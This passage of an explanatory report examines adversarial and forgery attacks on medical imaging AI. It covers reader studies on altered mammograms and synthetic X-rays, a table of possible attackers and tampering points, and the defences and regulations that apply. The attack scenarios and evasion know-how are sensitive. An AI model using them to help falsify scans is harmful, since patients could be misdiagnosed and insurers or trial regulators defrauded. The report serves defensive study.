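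| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 74 | 364 | 438 |
| Classified correctly before alteration | 44 (59.5%) | 319 (87.6%) | 363 (82.9%) |
| Of these, reversed by the alteration | 42 (95.5%) | 209 (65.5%) | 251 (69.1%) |

Zhou and colleagues found that removing a tumour from an image almost always changed the classifier's diagnosis, while adding one did so about two times in three. The result for removal is based on only 44 images, because the classifier had already missed 40% of the cancers. They tested no other classifier, so a better one might give different results.

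The images in the table measured 1,728 by 1,408 pixels. The researchers also made smaller versions, of 1,024 by 832 pixels, and concluded that the larger ones were more likely to fool the classifier. They based this on the AUC, calculated as if the diagnosis the forger wanted were the true one, which was 0.94 for the larger images and 0.79 for the smaller ones. But the larger and smaller forged images reversed almost the same share of correct diagnoses, 69.1% and 69.4%, so resolution may not matter much.

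### Training radiologists to recognise the changes

Five breast radiologists then labelled images as real, fake or uncertain. Four had between 7 and 14 years of experience, and the fifth had less than one. They first saw 100 mammograms they knew were real. They then saw another 100 real ones without being told they were real, and three of the five recognised only 53% to 60% of them as real. A radiologist who looks for tampering may therefore find it in many genuine images.

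In the main test, the radiologists judged 436 images, half of them altered. They then studied 100 examples, each showing an original, its altered version and the difference between them, with no explanation of what to look for. Finally, they judged 440 new images, half of them altered.

| Recognised correctly, % (before → after training) | Altered images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 (14 years) | 29 → 30 | 94 → 85 |
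| Reader 2 (13 years) | 51 → 65 | 65 → 49 |
| Reader 3 (12 years) | 35 → 51 | 100 → 97 |
| Reader 4 (7 years) | 71 → 70 | 94 → 95 |
| Reader 5 (under 1 year) | 44 → 27 | 61 → 65 |
| Average | 46 → 49 | 83 → 78 |

The readers' mean accuracy on all images was 64% both before and after the training, which gives little support to Zhou and colleagues' view that the training is promising. Reader 3 clearly improved. Reader 2 caught more altered images but also doubted more real ones, which suggests the reader became more suspicious rather than more skilled. Reader 5 became much worse at spotting alterations. A longer course with feedback might work better.

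Before training, the readers caught on average 46% of the images with added tumours and 43% of those with tumours removed. The second figure is more worrying, because a patient whose tumour has been removed from the mammogram may go untreated. However, the readers didn't have to diagnose anything, so the study does not show how many altered images would have led them to a wrong diagnosis.

### Synthetic chest X-rays

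Image generators can now produce convincing X-rays without special training. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two general-purpose commercial models, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview. They started from 320 real X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs or pneumonia. For each case, each model made one image from a written description alone and another by editing the normal X-ray of a person of the same sex and similar age, for a total of 1,280 synthetic images.

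Four radiologists with 4 to 20 years of experience judged the real and synthetic images one at a time. They knew each patient's age, sex and supposed disease, but not how many images were synthetic. They caught 45.0% of the synthetic images and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the real ones. Edited X-rays were much harder to catch than those made from text:

| Synthetic images caught, % | Made from text | Edited from a normal X-ray |
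|---|---|---|
| gpt-image-2 | 48.7 | 30.2 |
| gemini-3-pro-image-preview | 63.5 | 37.8 |

The radiologists often disagreed about which of the edited images were fake. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A hospital could not expect a second radiologist to reliably settle whether an image was fake.

Wang and colleagues then showed each radiologist the edited images he or she had missed, each beside the corresponding real X-ray. The radiologists picked out the fake 79% of the time for gpt-image-2 and 84% for the Gemini model, where guessing would give 50%. Side-by-side comparison helps, but hospitals seldom have a matching real image.

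Synthetic images made up 80% of this test. They would be rare in a hospital, so most alarms would be false, as with any detector that flags several per cent of genuine scans. Radiologists might also look less carefully if they expected every image to be real.

A third study first tested readers who had no reason to expect fakes. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes how Tordjman and colleagues recruited 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries. The radiologists rated the technical quality of X-rays, some of them made with ChatGPT, and then answered whether they had noticed anything unusual. Only 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) specifies that 7 of the 17 recognised that synthetic images were present. Once the researchers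 had told the radiologists that some images were synthetic, the group's mean accuracy in telling real from synthetic was 75%.

The first result is closer to hospital practice, because nobody normally asks a radiologist whether a scan is genuine. Experience did not help in this study either. Tordjman advises looking for images that are too perfect, with overly smooth bones, unusually symmetrical lungs and very clean fractures. Images from newer generators may not show these signs.

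### Why invisible changes need a different test

None of these detection rates applies directly to an evasion attack that changes pixels by one grey level. The three studies used images whose visible content was false, whereas an adversarial image still shows the patient's true condition, so a radiologist can notice only that the model's answer is wrong.

Zhou and colleagues argue that an expert can catch invisible noise more easily than a forged tumour, because the model's answer does not match what the scan plainly shows. The argument works if the radiologist forms an independent opinion and trusts it. It is weaker for borderline cases. Finlayson and colleagues point out that specialists often disagree even on well-defined tasks, so if an attacker alters only ambiguous scans, the wrong answer looks defensible to reviewers.

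How well clinicians protect patients against evasion attacks remains unmeasured. An experiment to measure this would give radiologists adversarial scans with the model's wrong diagnosis and count how often they accept it, while a control group reads the same scans without the model. None of the three reader studies did this.

### Who might attack, and by what route

Finlayson and colleagues begin with the financial motive for attacks. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one estimate put the cost of medical fraud as high as $272 billion in 2011. Insurers already use staff and software to look for unjustified claims. The researchers expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm's confirmation of some diagnoses before paying, which would give people a reason to deceive the algorithm.

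Drug trials offer a larger financial incentive to manipulate scans. In one study, the median cancer drug had earned $1.67 billion four years after approval. Regulators accept some measurements from scans, such as tumour size, as evidence that a drug works. If a model made those measurements, a company could alter the scans slightly so that its drug appeared to succeed, and the images would still look right if the company later published them.

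The first three rows of the next table come from scenarios by Finlayson and colleagues. The last row combines warnings from Zhou and colleagues and from Tordjman.

| Attacker | Possible aim | Where the image could change |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic paid for each procedure | Approval for unnecessary treatment | Before the scan reaches the insurer's model, or at the camera lens |
| Company running a drug trial | A better result for its drug | Before the model measures the tumours |
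| Insurer | Fewer operations to pay for | After the clinic has submitted the scan |
| Intruder or malware | A false diagnosis, or general disruption | In the hospital's network or image archive |

Only the intruder has to break in, since the others handle the scans as part of their work.

Some features of medicine make attacks easier. Technicians take scans with standard positions and exposures, so an adversarial perturbation need not survive changes in lighting or angle, as it would on a road sign. When Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2018, record systems from different suppliers had no common way to verify that a file was intact. Hospitals are also slow to replace software. In 2013, most US hospitals still used a disease-coding system published in 1978, although its successor had appeared in 1990. A diagnostic model with a known weakness could therefore stay in use for years.

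All of these scenarios are hypothetical, and the first three also require someone to let a model's answer decide a payment or a trial result. If a person reads the scan as well, the attacker has to fool that person too.

### Is simpler fraud enough?

A sceptic would reply that people can defraud insurers without adversarial inputs. Finlayson and colleagues' own paper describes a dermatologist in Florida who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. It also cites evidence that some doctors bill for the highest allowable amount more than 90% of the time. US authorities charged 455 people in a single national operation against healthcare fraud, according to IBTimes UK's *How Greedy Medics Used the Homeless, the Dead and Anxious Teen Athletes* (2026).

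Finlayson and colleagues argue that simple methods of fraud will stop working as insurers check more claims automatically. Suppose an insurer's model has to confirm a melanoma before the insurer pays for surgery. A dermatologist could send a photograph of another patient's melanoma, but medical images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so the insurer could detect the substitution by comparing the picture with earlier ones of the same patient or by searching for the same lesion in previous claims. Adversarial noise changes the model's output but leaves the patient's identifying features in place.

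That was a good argument in 2018, but image generators have since given fraudsters another option. Wang and colleagues warn that a person could alter their own normal chest X-ray so that it appears to show disease, then use it to claim insurance or a disability certificate. Such a forgery could deceive a human reviewer as well as a model, and a person can make one with just a written request to a commercial service. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the edited X-ray would still pass an identity check. The images from gpt-image-2 had a structural similarity of 0.68 to the original X-rays, where 1 means identical, so the editing had changed more than a small patch.

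For ordinary insurance fraud, edited images now seem to be a more practical threat than adversarial noise. Adversarial noise still has an advantage when a model's reading decides the outcome but experts may inspect the images later, as in the drug trial. It may also suit someone who wants to harm a particular patient without leaving a visible forgery. These uses are narrower than a threat to every diagnostic model, but the money at stake in a drug trial could justify considerable effort.

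### Reported incidents

Public examples of an evasion attack on a working diagnostic model are hard to find. Finlayson and colleagues describe possible attacks, Zhou and colleagues describe how intruders could alter an image, and Wang and colleagues state that they did not study actual fraud. None of them gives a case from a hospital. Healthcare fraud with AI-generated material is a more immediate concern for insurers, who are strengthening their own AI defences against it (Recamara, 2026, *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect*). This kind of fraud is different from using small perturbations to fool a classifier.

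The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that attacks don't happen, because an altered scan looks normal and the model's wrong answer looks like an ordinary error. If a classifier already misreads 5% of scans, a hospital has little reason to investigate one more mistake, and a clinic that profits from the error will not report it.

Hospitals could collect better evidence if each scanner computed a hash of every image at capture, as Finlayson and colleagues suggest. A hash is a short code calculated from the file, and changing even one pixel by one grey level changes it. An auditor could later recompute the hashes of the scans the model had read and investigate any that did not match the originals. The check would have to allow for legitimate processing, since compressing a file or adjusting its contrast also changes the hash. It would also miss a patch stuck to the camera lens, because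 the patch alters the image before the hash is computed.

Tordjman recommends a related safeguard, a cryptographic signature linked to the technologist who takes the image. Both methods verify the image's origin rather than its appearance, so they would help against forged tumours as well as invisible noise, provided the attacker does not control the scanner or the signing key.

### Diagnostic models in real hospitals

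AI already affects who is diagnosed with cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports results from a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. These figures measure performance on ordinary mammograms, not manipulated ones.

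Hospitals have also trained models together on real patient data without pooling it. In *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, Dayan, Roth and colleagues (2021) trained a model on data from 20 institutions. It used chest X-rays, vital signs and laboratory results to predict how much oxygen a patient arriving at an emergency department would need after 24 and 72 hours. Its average AUC was above 0.92, and across the sites its AUC was 16% higher than that of models each institution trained alone.

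Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger study, *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*. Seventy-one sites on six continents contributed MRI scans of 6,314 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The federated model outlined the part of the tumour that surgeons could target 33% better than a model trained on public data, and the tumour's full extent 23% better.

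Both studies show that real institutions can overcome the practical difficulties of federated training and obtain a better model, but neither tested evasion attacks. The COVID-19 model might be somewhat harder to fool than an image classifier, because an attacker who altered only the X-ray would leave the vital signs and blood tests unchanged. That depends on how much weight the model gives to the image, which researchers could test by attacking the finished model.

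Defences are further from clinical use than the models they are meant to protect. Ma, Joel, Darzi, Fime and their colleagues all tested defences on stored images, which the federated studies divided among simulated hospitals. Their results therefore do not directly measure how often a detector would interrupt work in a radiology department or how staff would respond.

A hospital could measure a detector's false positive rate at little risk to patients by running it beside the diagnostic model for several months without showing staff its alarms. Researchers would count how many genuine scans it flagged, separately for each scanner. They could also measure detection under the same conditions by running altered copies of past scans through a parallel test system. This would not prove that the detector is secure against informed attackers, but the false positive rate would come from daily practice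 instead of a few hundred images.

### What the US regulator recommends

In January 2025 the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit when seeking permission to sell an AI-enabled device. Its cybersecurity section lists "model evasion", the agency's term for evasion attacks, alongside poisoned data and attempts to copy a model or extract its training data.

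The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider defending against evasion with adversarial training and strict checks that inputs match expected patterns. It also asks those who use adversarial training to explain how they managed any loss of accuracy. That request is sensible because some of the retinal models in Dong and colleagues' benchmark lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images.

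The recommended testing is less specific. Manufacturers should explain why their cybersecurity tests are appropriate for the model's risks, and should include at least two:

- fuzz testing, which feeds the software malformed inputs to see whether it fails;
- penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the system.

A manufacturer could perform both without running a gradient attack. An adversarial scan is well formed, with the right format and size and a permitted value for every pixel, so a simple input check would probably let it through. The draft's cybersecurity section does not specify a perturbation budget, a minimum robust accuracy or an adaptive attack.

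In the draft, the FDA also asks manufacturers to describe how they trained the model, for example by federated or active learning, and to give details of any pre-trained model. These details would help a reviewer judge security as well as accuracy, because shared pre-training made transfer attacks on retinal images much more effective in Bortsova and colleagues' experiments. The draft also describes plans for monitoring a device after sale, including changes in its input data, but the FDA generally does not require such plans for devices cleared through its most common route, which relies on similarity to a device already on the market.

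The recommendations are not binding, and the document was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had put finishing it on the lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it moved up to the top priorities for fiscal 2027. The agency therefore aims to finish it by the end of September 2027.

FDA's general guidance on device security, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), is already final. It was issued in February and replaced a version from June 2025. It covers the design, labelling and documentation of devices with cybersecurity risks, and explains how manufacturers can meet their legal duties for "cyber devices", broadly those with software that can connect to the internet. Those duties are binding, though the guidance is not. Good general security would make it harder for an intruder to reach the scans,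 but would do less to stop a clinic from altering its own scans.

### What the European Union will require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers adversarial images. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need approval from an independent assessor. Most software that diagnoses disease from scans probably falls into this group.

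Such systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Where appropriate, the manufacturer must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The article lists poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Detectors and adversarial training could therefore both help a manufacturer comply.

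Article 15 gives no numerical standard either. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, and the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks. If a test with FGSM is enough to meet those benchmarks and technical standards, a manufacturer could comply with a model that PGD defeats easily.

The article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. This phrase fits an intruder better than a clinic that alters scans before submitting them, or a hospital that legitimately receives a federated model and then uses the weights to attack another member. The separate wording on deceptive inputs does not specify who makes them, so a regulator could still expect protection against insiders.

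Under the Act as adopted, these duties were to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, manufacturers of diagnostic imaging models did not yet have to comply with Article 15 in December 2026.
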